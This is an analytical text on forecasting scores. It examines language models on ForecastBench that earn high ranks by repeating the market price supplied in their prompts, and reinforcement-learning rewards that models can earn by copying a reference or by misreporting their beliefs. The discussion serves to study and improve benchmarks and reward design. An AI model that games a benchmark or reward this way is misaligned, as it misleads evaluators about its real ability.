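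Ninety copies protect the crowd's forecast against a careless forecaster, but they slow its response to news just as much. A median can be even slower to move than a mean. Suppose ten bots always copy a site's median, which stands at 70%, and nine people then read important news and all move to 90%. The median of the nineteen forecasts is still 70%, so the bots stay there too. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight in its median, which helps when copiers enter a forecast and never return, but would not help against bots that constantly renew their forecasts. A site could avoid the problem by leaving copying bots out of the median.

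Agreement is also informative only if the people who agree have looked for reasons to disagree. Readers can trust the crowd's forecast more if ninety people research the question and all arrive at it, but they learn nothing if ninety bots repeat it. Both cases look the same on the site, so rewarding agreement would attract bots as well as researchers.

The practical case for allowing some copying is that a forecasting site needs members. Roesch wrote that getting people to forecast at all had been a much bigger problem for Cultivate Labs than any distortion in which questions they chose. Metaculus dropped the Relative score partly because negative scores discouraged people. Newcomers who start near the median and adjust it slightly also get practice. These benefits come from people who add at least a little thought, so they are a weak reason to give exact copiers prize money that would otherwise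 go to people who did the research.

Sempere and Lawsen suggest a way to credit deference without encouraging people to copy by hand. The site could assign every member the crowd's median on each question until she enters her own forecast, and then average her Brier scores over all the questions. Copying the median would add nothing, because everyone would already have it by default. A bad median would also worsen the scores of members who had not corrected it. But the rule would not specially reward the first people to answer a question, who have no crowd to defer to and who supply the forecasts that others copy.

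## Language models that copy the market price on ForecastBench

On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for language models, many models receive a market price along with the question, so they don't have to look up the crowd's forecast as a copier on a public forecasting site would. Several have scored well by repeating that price. Basic language models seem to add almost no information to it, while a few systems that do their own research may add a little.

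### Questions and freeze values

ForecastBench asks for probabilities of events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, describe the original design, which had 1,000 questions in each two-weekly round. Half of them combined two other questions. By October 2025, a round had 500 questions of two kinds, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*:

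- *Market questions* come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.
- *Dataset questions* come from templates that a program fills in from public data. One asks whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its average over the previous year.

The leaderboard gives both kinds equal weight.

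ForecastBench builds each question set ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey human forecasters. For each market question, it records the market or crowd forecast on the day the set is built, called the *freeze value*. Dataset questions also have a freeze value, but it is the level of the series on that day, such as a chess player's rating, so a model cannot submit it as a probability.

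ForecastBench has two main leaderboards, Baseline and Tournament. Baseline models receive no market forecasts and have no search tools. Tournament models receive the freeze value and may use any aid, including web search.

The original rules also favoured copying because, until a market question resolved, ForecastBench scored each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast. Suppose the freeze value is 45%, the true chance is 60%, and the market has reached 47% a month later. A model that copied the freeze value gets a provisional penalty of 0.0004, while a model that forecast 60% gets 0.0169. Karger and colleagues justified this scoring by arguing that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as resolution approaches. The final score used the outcome, but until then the provisional scores counted on the leaderboard and rewarded agreement with the crowd, much like the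 methods that score people against their peers.

### How the leaderboard adjusts for difficulty

The institute wants to compare models that answered different questions, sometimes years apart, so it adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. For dataset questions it uses the kind of statistical model described earlier, with separate effects for forecasters and questions. For market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, it subtracts the market's own score:

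adjusted score = model's Brier score − Brier score of the market price on the due date.

This is a reference-relative score with the sign reversed, so a negative number means the model beat the market. As shown earlier, the subtraction does not change the ranking of models that answer the same questions.

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown a *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

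index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Perfect foresight scores 100, and a forecast of 50% on every question scores 50. For market questions, the leaderboard first adds the market's average Brier score back to the adjusted score, so that the number under the square root is normally positive.

Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that the index is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but a reader pointed out that it is not. On a single question, a forecaster who believes 70% expects an index of 58 if she reports 70% but 70 if she reports 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the mistake and said it does not affect the ranking, since taking the square root of averages does not change their order.

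### GPT-4.5

In October 2025, the most accurate language model on the Tournament leaderboard was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. Its adjusted Brier score was 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. It also led the other models on market questions, although several of them were newer.

Bastani and colleagues attribute this result to copying. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

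The correlation alone is weaker evidence than it looks. If prices have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across questions, a model could move every price up or down by about 4 points and still have a correlation of 0.994. The median distance shows that most of GPT-4.5's changes were much smaller.

Models without the market price improved faster. On market questions, the best Brier score fell by 0.036 a year on the Baseline leaderboard and by 0.015 a year on the Tournament leaderboard. Bastani and colleagues say that the Baseline figure better reflects real progress. It does exclude copying from the prompt, but part of the difference is probably because models without the price start with much less accurate forecasts and so have more room to improve. A model that copies a good price can improve further only by beating the market.

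The same pattern appeared in the first round, in July 2024. Vaticinus Research ranked 130 configurations, each a model with a particular prompt, and found that 14 of the top 15 had been given the market price. The winner, a version of GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.100 on market questions. The market price scored 0.069, so a program that submitted it unchanged would have beaten all 130.

Bastani and colleagues note that copying the current market price would work better than copying the freeze value, which is ten days old by the due date. A model with web access could look up the current price, so hiding the freeze value prevents copying only by models that cannot search.

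### The copier line

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates what a model would score by submitting the freeze value on every market question. Dominus is a pseudonym, but anyone can check the index values against the published formula. On 11 August 2026, the market's average Brier score was 0.0769 for the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions where Dominus knew both prices, the freeze value scored 0.0076 worse. The copier's index is therefore

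100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.93.

The table compares this "copier line" with other scores on market questions.

| Forecast | Adjusted Brier score (lower is better) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Best system from Cassi AI | −0.022 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.017 | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Freeze value (the copier line) | +0.008 | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the freeze value | about +0.025 | 68.1 |
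| ForecastBench's own models, without it | about +0.158 | 51.5 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below the copier line, so they would have done at least as well by submitting the number in the question file.

Dominus also tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, to see whether each entry's difference from the market could be due to chance. Dominus estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling each entry's questions. With so many tests, some entries will look better or worse than the market by luck, so Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, set to limit the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

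These counts come from Dominus's own processing of the benchmark's public data. The adjusted score compares models with the price on the due date, which was more accurate than the freeze value they were given, so a model that copied the freeze value could be among the 442 that Dominus describes as worse than the price they were handed. The 527 entries also appear to include some of ForecastBench's own runs without a price. Comparing leaderboard entries with the copier line is therefore a better guide to how many were less accurate than the supplied price.

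The finding that no entry was significantly better is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test could not have detected a single better entry. To pass the correction alone, an entry would need a p-value below about 0.0001, but Dominus resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times, which cannot produce a p-value below 0.0005. At least six entries would have had to reach that minimum for any to pass.

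Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) stand out. Dominus argues that it is fair to use the uncorrected p-values because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it was already leading on many of the same questions.

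A forecast close to the market price also does not prove that a system copied it. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a point of the market price on 67% of questions, and another on 58%. But about half of all market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters will often agree closely. Dominus says the figures measure how closely forecasts match the market price, not how a system reached them.

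The copier line has to be recalculated for each date, because the index depends on how well the market has done on the questions resolved so far. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported in April 2026 that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Copying the market price on the due date would have scored 76.3 at that time, slightly more than the best AI system. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score hadn't changed. The market's average Brier score had risen by 37%, which lowered everyone's index.

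Dominus recommends that ForecastBench draw the copier line on its leaderboard and publish the adjusted score beside the index. This would take almost no work and would show readers how much of a score a model could have earned by copying the market price.

### Running the same models with and without the price

ForecastBench runs some of its own models twice on the same questions, once with the freeze value and once without. Comparing these runs gives better evidence of the price's effect than comparing different models. Dominus matched 2,916 pairs of forecasts from 30 runs and found that the price improved the index in 29 of the runs, by a median of 15.7 points.

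Even when given the market price, the models scored 68.1, less than the 70.93 they would have earned by repeating it, so their changes made the forecasts worse on average. Their Brier score was worse by about 0.017. If the prices had been exactly right, random changes of about 13 percentage points would have had the same effect.

Seeing the market price improved scores in three analyses, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Dominus's median scores of 51.5 and 68.1 correspond to a difference of about 0.13 in Brier score. Vaticinus Research compared 46 matched pairs of configurations from the July 2024 round, using 17 models, and found a median improvement of 0.033. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original results, the Brier score on market questions improved from 0.133 to 0.107 with the freeze value. The analyses cover different rounds, models and prompts, which may explain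 why their estimates differ.

In the original results, giving the models the market price improved their scores but giving them recent news articles did not, which is a further sign that the improvement came from the price.

### Measuring incremental information

A better Brier score does not show whether a model knows anything that the market does not. Vaticinus Research tries to measure this incremental information directly. It fits two statistical models to the outcomes of past questions. One predicts the outcome from the market price alone:

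log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price.

The other also uses the forecast:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price + c × log-odds of the forecast.

The constants a, b and c are the values that best fit the outcomes. Incremental information is the average improvement in log score from including the forecast, measured in *nats*. An exact copy of the price adds zero because the forecast term duplicates the price term.

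In the earlier example, the crowd says 70% on every question, but the researcher can tell which questions have a 90% chance and which have a 50% chance. This knowledge adds 0.10 nats per question. Correcting a price of 47.8% when the true chance is 50% adds only 0.001 nats.

An extra term always improves the fit to past outcomes a little, even if it is pure noise. With N questions, the expected improvement from noise is 1/(2N) nats, which is 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. Vaticinus Research corrects for this by subtracting the expected improvement from its main estimates for models and superforecasters.

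Across 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, frontier language models added an average of about 0.001 nats after the correction. The figure did not rise over that period, although the later models were much more capable. In the July 2024 round, the only one with published human forecasts, superforecasters added about 0.09 nats each, close to the researcher's 0.10 in the example.

Superforecasters and models did not answer all the same questions. On the 56 market questions that the superforecasters answered, they added 0.084 nats and the models added nothing. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.004 to 0.177, so the data support a human advantage but leave its size very uncertain.

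The paired runs suggest that the models had little information of their own to discard. Receiving the price moved their forecasts a median of 7.7 percentage points closer to it. If they had been discarding useful research, their incremental information should have fallen. Without the correction for noise, it rose from 0.0008 to 0.0028 nats, but both values are practically zero.

The comparison with humans calls for caution because it comes from an unrefereed preprint and rests on only one human round. The humans may also have had an advantage because the market price was out of date. Vaticinus Research gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on the superforecasters' 56 questions, while Dominus gives the price on the due date a score of 0.100 on 57. One extra question cannot explain that difference, so Vaticinus Research probably used the older freeze value. The superforecasters had nine days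 to forecast and could read news that moved the market during that time. Their median forecast beat the market by 0.044 in Vaticinus Research's figures but by only 0.017 in Dominus's. Some of the 0.09 nats may therefore come from news that the market price also reflected by the due date.

Most of the models in the study were also basic models that could not search for information. A market price already reflects the news, so a model with older knowledge and no search tool is unlikely to improve on it. Systems submitted by outside teams, many of which do their own research, added 0.004 nats on average. That advantage almost disappears when Vaticinus Research leaves out those systems' best round, so it is only weak evidence that research helps.

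### The AIA Forecaster

A system from Bridgewater, an investment firm, gives stronger evidence that a language model can add to a market price. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe how it works:

1. Several copies of a language model research the question separately, each choosing its next search in light of what it has found.
2. A supervising model looks for disagreements between them and runs further searches to settle them.
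3. A statistical correction moves the combined forecast further from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious.

Alur and colleagues tested the system on 1,610 questions from liquid prediction markets, where many people trade and prices should be hard to beat. The system's forecasts were slightly less accurate than the market prices. But combining the two gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that the prices did not reflect.

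This is consistent with the near-zero average for the models on ForecastBench. The AIA Forecaster is one carefully built system with extensive search, while the average covers hundreds of mostly basic configurations, so a useful system could exist without raising it much.

The two results also use different measures, and a forecast can deserve considerable weight while adding very little. Suppose that the market's errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around the true chance, that a system's errors have a standard deviation of 7 points, and that the two are independent. The best weight for the system in an average is

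5²/(5² + 7²) = 0.34,

or about a third. The average then has a squared error of 16.6 points², compared with 25 for the market. In the usual units, that improves the Brier score by 0.0008. For events with a chance near 50%, it is worth about 0.0017 nats, hardly more than the average that Vaticinus Research reports for language models.

The main doubt about the AIA result is that much of the test used past events. Even one article from after the forecast date can give the system information that the market did not have. Alur and colleagues built a process to detect such leaks and report that the system was also competitive with market prices in a modest live test. More generally, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, argues against trusting claims that models match superforecasters when the evidence comes from questions that have already resolved, because many of the studies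 report problems with leaked information.

Betting with real money avoids this problem. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported in September 2026 that FutureSearch, a forecasting startup, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio. The company bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI's forecast differs from the market price. The profit is a small sign of incremental information, but three months of profit could easily be luck, and newspapers are more likely to write about traders who win.

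### How many questions it takes to identify an improver

A model that adds information to the market price may be indistinguishable on a leaderboard from one that copies it. Suppose the true chance is 50% on every question and the market price is 45%. A copier submits 45% and an improver submits 50%. The improver's Brier score is 0.0525 better when the event happens and 0.0475 worse when it does not. Its average advantage is 0.0025, with a standard deviation of 0.05 per question.

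Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.05/√n. For the expected advantage to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the scorer needs

n = (1.96 × 0.05/0.0025)² ≈ 1,500 questions.

Even then, the improver has only about a 50% chance of a statistically significant result. For an 80% chance, the scorer needs about 3,100 questions.

The number depends heavily on how wrong the price is, as the table shows for events with a true chance of 50%.

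| Error in the market price | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 380 |
| 5 points | 1,500 |
| 2 points | 9,600 |
| 1 point | 38,000 |

A round of ForecastBench has 250 market questions. If they all resolved and the market price was five percentage points off on each, a model that copied the price would still rank ahead of one that improved on it about 20% of the time. With 57 questions, the number that had resolved for the superforecasters, this would happen about 40% of the time.

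Changing the score does not help. The log score gives the improver an average advantage of 0.005 with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is the same ratio. Subtracting the market's score sets the copier's total to exactly zero but leaves the improver's total as noisy as before. Incremental information ranks individual models even less reliably. When Vaticinus Research split the questions in half and ranked the configurations on each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.87 for the Brier score and 0.09 for incremental information.

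Large corrections are much easier to detect. The researcher who can tell the 90% questions from the 50% ones has an average advantage of 0.04 and would reach the threshold after about 65 questions. A benchmark of a few hundred questions can therefore identify forecasters who sometimes find major errors in the price, but not those who regularly make small corrections.

A scorer can also look for copies without waiting for outcomes, as Bastani and colleagues did for GPT-4.5. This check catches exact copies but is easy to evade. If a program randomly moved each market price two percentage points up or down, its forecasts would add no information but would no longer match the market, and its score would worsen by an average of only 0.0004 per question.

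### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the best of them and the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. It searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models, and has another model analyse their reasoning.

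The p-value for the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate overall was 0.41. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value means only that the data do not rule out equal accuracy. On market questions, Cassi's lead in adjusted Brier score was only 0.005, while the 95% interval for each score extended almost 0.02 in either direction. The institute said that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and warned that the comparison with 2024 forecasts was becoming less reliable.

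Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied a week later that the human forecasts all came from a single exercise in July 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. On market questions, the difficulty adjustment links the two periods through the market price, so it assumes that the market was as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026.

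Good Judgment also said that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and that teams usually do better. Karger and colleagues say the 39 superforecasters worked alone for roughly the first half of a nine-day exercise, after which they could see each other's forecasts and reasoning and discuss every question. They did not have months to update their forecasts, as they normally would for Good Judgment's clients.

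Its other main objection was that the announcement did not mention copying, so nobody knew whether the leading systems were forecasting or just collecting market prices. The copier line partly answers this for Cassi's system. On a representative set of questions, copying the freeze value would have scored about 71, and copying the price on the due date about 72. Cassi's system scored 76.6, well above both, so copying these prices alone probably doesn't explain its score. But the system may still have started from the price and made a few good corrections.

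Superforecasters could also copy the market price. According to Dominus, their question set also included the freeze values, and one superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Parity on these questions therefore means that humans and AI made similarly useful changes to a price that both could see, and they might not be equally accurate without one.

Good Judgment pointed to a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions as better evidence. An AI system only matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters beat the market, for example by forecasting a cut in September 2025 with 100% confidence when the market was in the low 90s. However, the Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, and being certain instead of 93% confident improves the Brier score on one decision by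 just 0.005.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would allow a comparison on the same questions. Metaculus already runs contests in which professionals and bots forecast at the same time. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

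## Training rewards that can be earned by repeating a supplied value

Developers can train a language model to forecast by *reinforcement learning*. The model answers a question, a program gives the answer a number called a *reward*, and an update to the model makes well-rewarded answers more likely. For forecasts, the reward can be the Brier score with its sign reversed, calculated from an outcome the model does not yet know. Nobody has to write example answers or judge the reasoning. But if the prompt contains a market price, the model can earn a good reward by repeating it. Subtracting the price's score from the reward does not prevent this, and several changes that would prevent it give the model a reason to misreport its beliefs.

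### Why training favours repeating the price

Under a strictly proper reward, the best policy is to start from the market price and correct it where it is wrong. But copying the price is much easier to learn and brings most of the available gain. On ForecastBench, models that were given the market price would have gained about 0.017 per question on average by copying it. Finding and correcting an error of five percentage points would gain only 0.0025, which is hard to distinguish from luck.

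Reinforcement learning can also strengthen only the answers that a model tries. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models to set prices in a simulated market. One simulated rival kept undercutting the model unless it responded with a costly price war. This would have earned 5% more than the best alternative. In nine training runs, the models tried it only 5 to 23 times each in about 40,000 opportunities, and none learned it. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war, the models learned it in all four runs. Similarly, a forecasting model that always repeats the price it is given never receives the reward that a correction would have earned.

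None of the forecasting experiments described below put a market price in the prompt and counted how often the trained model repeated it. The claim that models soon learn to repeat the price is therefore an inference from the reward and from how readily models copy without this training, as GPT-4.5 did on ForecastBench.

### Subtracting the price's score

*Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, is a common method for this kind of training. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer receives an *advantage*:

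advantage = its reward − average reward of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. (Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which causes a separate problem.)

Suppose the market price and the true chance are both 70%, and the model answers 60%, 70%, 70% and 80%. The developer can use the plain Brier reward, −(p − y)², or try to pay only for improvement by adding the price's own Brier score, (r − y)². If the event happens, the results are as follows:

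| Answer | Brier reward | Reward relative to the price | Advantage under either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.065 |
| 70% (twice) | −0.09 | 0 | +0.005 |
| 80% | −0.04 | +0.05 | +0.055 |

The relative reward is 0.09 higher for every answer, so the group's average is also 0.09 higher and the advantages stay the same. If the event does not happen, the constant is 0.49 and the advantages are +0.135, +0.005 and −0.145 under either reward. Averaged over the two outcomes, the copies have an advantage of +0.005 and the other answers −0.005. Training therefore moves the model towards the price equally whether or not the developer subtracts the price's score. Dividing by the spread does not change this, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the spread the same.

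The constant cancels exactly only if the scorer adds it to every answer, including those that don't state a probability. If the scorer leaves those answers out, adding the constant changes how heavily training penalizes them, but it doesn't change which probability is best.

GRPO in effect gives each answer a peer-relative score, with the model's other answers as the peers. Because 70% is the group's mean, the two copies gain the variance of the four answers, 0.005, under either outcome. If all four answers were 70%, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. GRPO therefore does little to move a model away from the price once it has settled there.

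ReMax, another training method, originally subtracted the reward of the model's most likely answer from the reward of a sampled answer to the same question. Both answers are scored on the same outcome, so the price's score again cancels if it is subtracted from both rewards. Once the model's most likely answer is the price itself, ReMax already rewards the sampled answer by its score minus the price's score.

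*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of ReMax that subtracts a learned prediction of the reward instead. If this prediction depends only on the prompt, it cannot anticipate the outcome, so the cancellation holds only on average. In the example, a copy of the price would have an advantage of +0.12 or −0.28 under the plain Brier reward, depending on the outcome, and zero under the relative reward. The average advantage is zero under both rewards. The relative reward makes training less noisy in this case, which may be useful, but it doesn't change which forecast earns the most.

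### Paying only for beating the price

The reference affects what the model learns only if it enters the reward in some way other than subtraction. For example, the reward could be 1 when the model's Brier score is better than the reference's and 0 otherwise, so an exact copy would get 0.

This reward is improper. Suppose the model assigns an event a 30% probability and the reference forecast is 10%. A report above 10% beats the reference only if the event happens, which has a 30% chance by the model's estimate. A report below 10% beats it only if the event doesn't happen, which has a 70% chance. The model therefore does best by reporting less than 10%, even though its own estimate is higher than the reference. Its best choice depends only on whether its estimate is above or below 50%, so its reports would show only that.

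Rewarding the size of the improvement without penalizing losses is no better. The table compares these rewards for the same belief and reference.

| Reward | Expected from honestly reporting 30% | Best report | Expected from the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier improvement on the reference | 0.04 | 30% | 0.04 |
| 1 for beating the reference | 0.30 | Anything below 10% | 0.70 |
| Brier improvement, with losses waived | 0.096 | 100% | 0.243 |
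| Profit on a one-share bet at the reference price | 0.20 | Anything above 10% | 0.20 |

In the last row, the model pays 0.10 for a share that pays 1 if the event happens, so it wins 0.90 or loses 0.10. If it reported less than 10%, it would sell a share at that price instead. These odds make up for the different chances of winning on each side, as in the earlier rule that tested whether a forecaster was above or below the crowd. Copying earns nothing. An honest report has the highest expected reward, but so does every other report on the same side of the price. A developer who wants probabilities would have to combine the bet with a strictly proper score.

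### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, this keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, however close they were. Suppose the true chance is 70% and the answers are 70% and 80%. The 80% answer scores better when the event happens and worse when it doesn't, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, although its expected Brier score is 0.01 worse.

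Larger groups can have the same problem. Suppose a model's answers cluster around p with a small spread s, and the true chance is q. If the event happens, raising an answer slightly improves its Brier reward at a rate of 2(1 − p), and the rewards in the group have a spread of about 2(1 − p)s. If the event does not happen, raising the answer costs 2p, and the spread is about 2ps. Averaged over the outcomes, the incentive to raise an answer is

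without division: 2q(1 − p) − 2(1 − q)p = 2(q − p)
with division: q/s − (1 − q)/s = (2q − 1)/s.

Without division, the incentive disappears when p reaches q. Division makes the incentive independent of p, so if the event is more likely than not, the reward keeps favoring higher answers all the way to 100%.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this in an experiment with 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true rate, and a very simple model could answer any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. With the log score as its reward, standard GRPO drove the answers to 1% in categories with a true rate below one half and to 99% in the others. Removing the division reduced *calibration error*, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the frequency of the event, from 0.239 to 0.002.

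In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, was trained to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In both experiments, accuracy (the share of answers on the correct side of 50%) was almost the same with and without the division, so a developer who measured only accuracy would not have noticed the calibration problem.

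Bereket and Leskovec also show that subtracting the group's average multiplies the expected advantage by (G − 1)/G for a group of G answers. This changes the speed of learning but not its direction.

With more than two possible outcomes, the division need not cause overconfidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove that, in a large group, it moves the model towards probabilities proportional to

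true chance of the outcome ÷ spread of the rewards if that outcome occurs.

Suppose three outcomes have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the spread of rewards is twice as large when the second occurs. The model then moves towards 59%, 18% and 24%, which wrongly ranks the third outcome above the second. The direction of the error also changes during training, because the spreads depend on the model's current answers.

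The division discourages copying in the sense that a model given a price of 70% would learn to answer 99% instead. But a forecast that exaggerates every price contains no more information than a copy, and it is less accurate.

### Two rewards for departing from a reference

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DualCast*, trained a model to revise a forecast in its prompt. A fast version of their system extends past share or energy prices into the future. A slow version receives the fast forecast together with past prices and news, and writes a revised forecast. The main part of its GRPO reward is

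(fast forecast's error − revised forecast's error) ÷ fast forecast's error,

which Zhao and colleagues limit to between −1 and +1. They also set a minimum for the denominator. Two smaller considerations in the reward are whether the model ranks assets correctly and whether it keeps to the required format.

A revision that repeats the fast forecast earns zero from the main part of the reward. But the subtraction cancels within a group, as before, so the effect comes from dividing by the fast forecast's error. As in the improper ratio score, this division makes mistakes reduce the reward more when the fast forecast was nearly right. Suppose the fast forecast is a return of 2%, and the model believes the true return will be 3% with a 40% chance and 6% with a 60% chance. A forecast of 6% has the smallest expected error, but it earns an average of 0.20 under the improvement reward, while a forecast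 of 3% earns 0.55. The model therefore earns more by staying closer to the fast forecast than its beliefs justify.

The revisions were nevertheless much more accurate than the fast forecasts. The table gives the average percentage error for forecasts 64 steps ahead.

| Test data | Fast forecast | Revision after supervised training | Revision after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, five-minute | 2.05 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
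| US shares, daily | 15.26 | 14.03 | 9.80 |
| Chinese shares, daily | 18.06 | 12.43 | 9.19 |
| US gasoline, weekly | 24.48 | 14.24 | 13.30 |

The system therefore learned to do more than copy, but the reference was weak. On the daily US shares, an off-the-shelf forecasting model, Chronos-2, had an error of 11.12%, well below the fast forecast's 15.26%. A liquid market price leaves much less room for improvement. When Zhao and colleagues removed the news in a separate test on daily US shares, the error rose only from 10.56% to 10.64%, so most of the gain came from better use of the numbers. None of the three versions in the table was trained with a plain error reward, so the comparison cannot show whether rewarding improvement was better than rewarding accuracy.

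When the task is to forecast a share's return, the obvious reference is today's price, and copying it means forecasting no change. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, used a reward that gives zero to a forecast of no change and to any forecast in the wrong direction. A forecast in the right direction earns

2 × (smaller of the forecast and actual moves) ÷ (sum of the two moves),

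ignoring their signs. A forecast of +3% therefore earns 0.75 if the share rises 5%, while +0.5% earns only 0.18.

This reward encourages bold forecasts. Suppose a share has a 55% chance of rising 4% and a 45% chance of falling 4%. The average return is +0.4%, but forecasting +0.4% earns an average reward of 0.10, while forecasting +4% earns an average of 0.55. By squared error, a forecast of +4% is far worse than repeating today's price.

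Training raised the average score of an eight-billion-parameter model from 24.0 to 47.0 out of 100. Guo and colleagues attribute 84.5% of the improvement to forecasting the size of moves better, and the rest to predicting their direction correctly more often. About a third of the improvement required no new information, since multiplying all the untrained model's forecasts by one well-chosen constant would have raised its score to 31.6. The remaining improvement suggests that the model also learned something about individual shares.

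### Training without the price

The most direct way to stop a model from copying the price is to leave the price out of the prompt. Turtel and colleagues appear to have done this. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no Polymarket questions, using the Brier reward. They describe the prompt as the question and news headlines from before the forecast date, and list no price. However, they don't print the full prompt, and a headline could have mentioned betting odds. They used Polymarket's prices to judge the forecasts afterwards.

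Turtel and colleagues also compared training methods. Standard GRPO, which divides by the spread, put 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or contained gibberish. The researchers then penalized such text and added another 100,000 program-generated training questions. The table shows the Brier scores on 1,265 later questions.

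| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 |
| Trained with GRPO, without the division | 0.192 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 |

The best result improved on the untrained model by 0.025, but a program that copied the price would have beaten that result by another 0.039. The training would therefore have looked like wasted effort on a leaderboard that allowed copying.

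The forecasts may still have contained information that the market price did not. In a simulation, Turtel and colleagues bought one share if the forecast was above the market price and bet against the event if it was below, adding a cent to the cost of each bet. The ReMax forecasts made $52 on bets costing $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. On questions where the market was confident, the bets did no better than chance. The untrained model also made a profit, so some of the gain may come from out-of-date prices or leaked news, although Turtel and colleagues checked for leaks.

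A model trained without the price must learn much of the information already reflected in it, and the reward gives the model as much credit for this as for new information. Its forecasts can then be combined with the price. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), a study of markets on which words companies will use in earnings calls, reports that such a combination improved predictions. However, the language model in that study had also seen the market's probability, with instructions to treat it as a baseline to evaluate.

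Withholding the price also rewards the model for learning to search. Ye and colleagues used 1,028 Polymarket events to train a model that could search and read news articles published before each forecast date. On later events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on the 0-to-2 scale. They divide a forecast's shortfall into an *information gap*, due to evidence the model failed to find, and a *reporting gap*, due to poor use of the evidence it found. They compared the versions from before and after training by giving one the evidence the other had gathered, and found that training had narrowed both gaps. A price in the prompt would have closed much of the information gap without any search.

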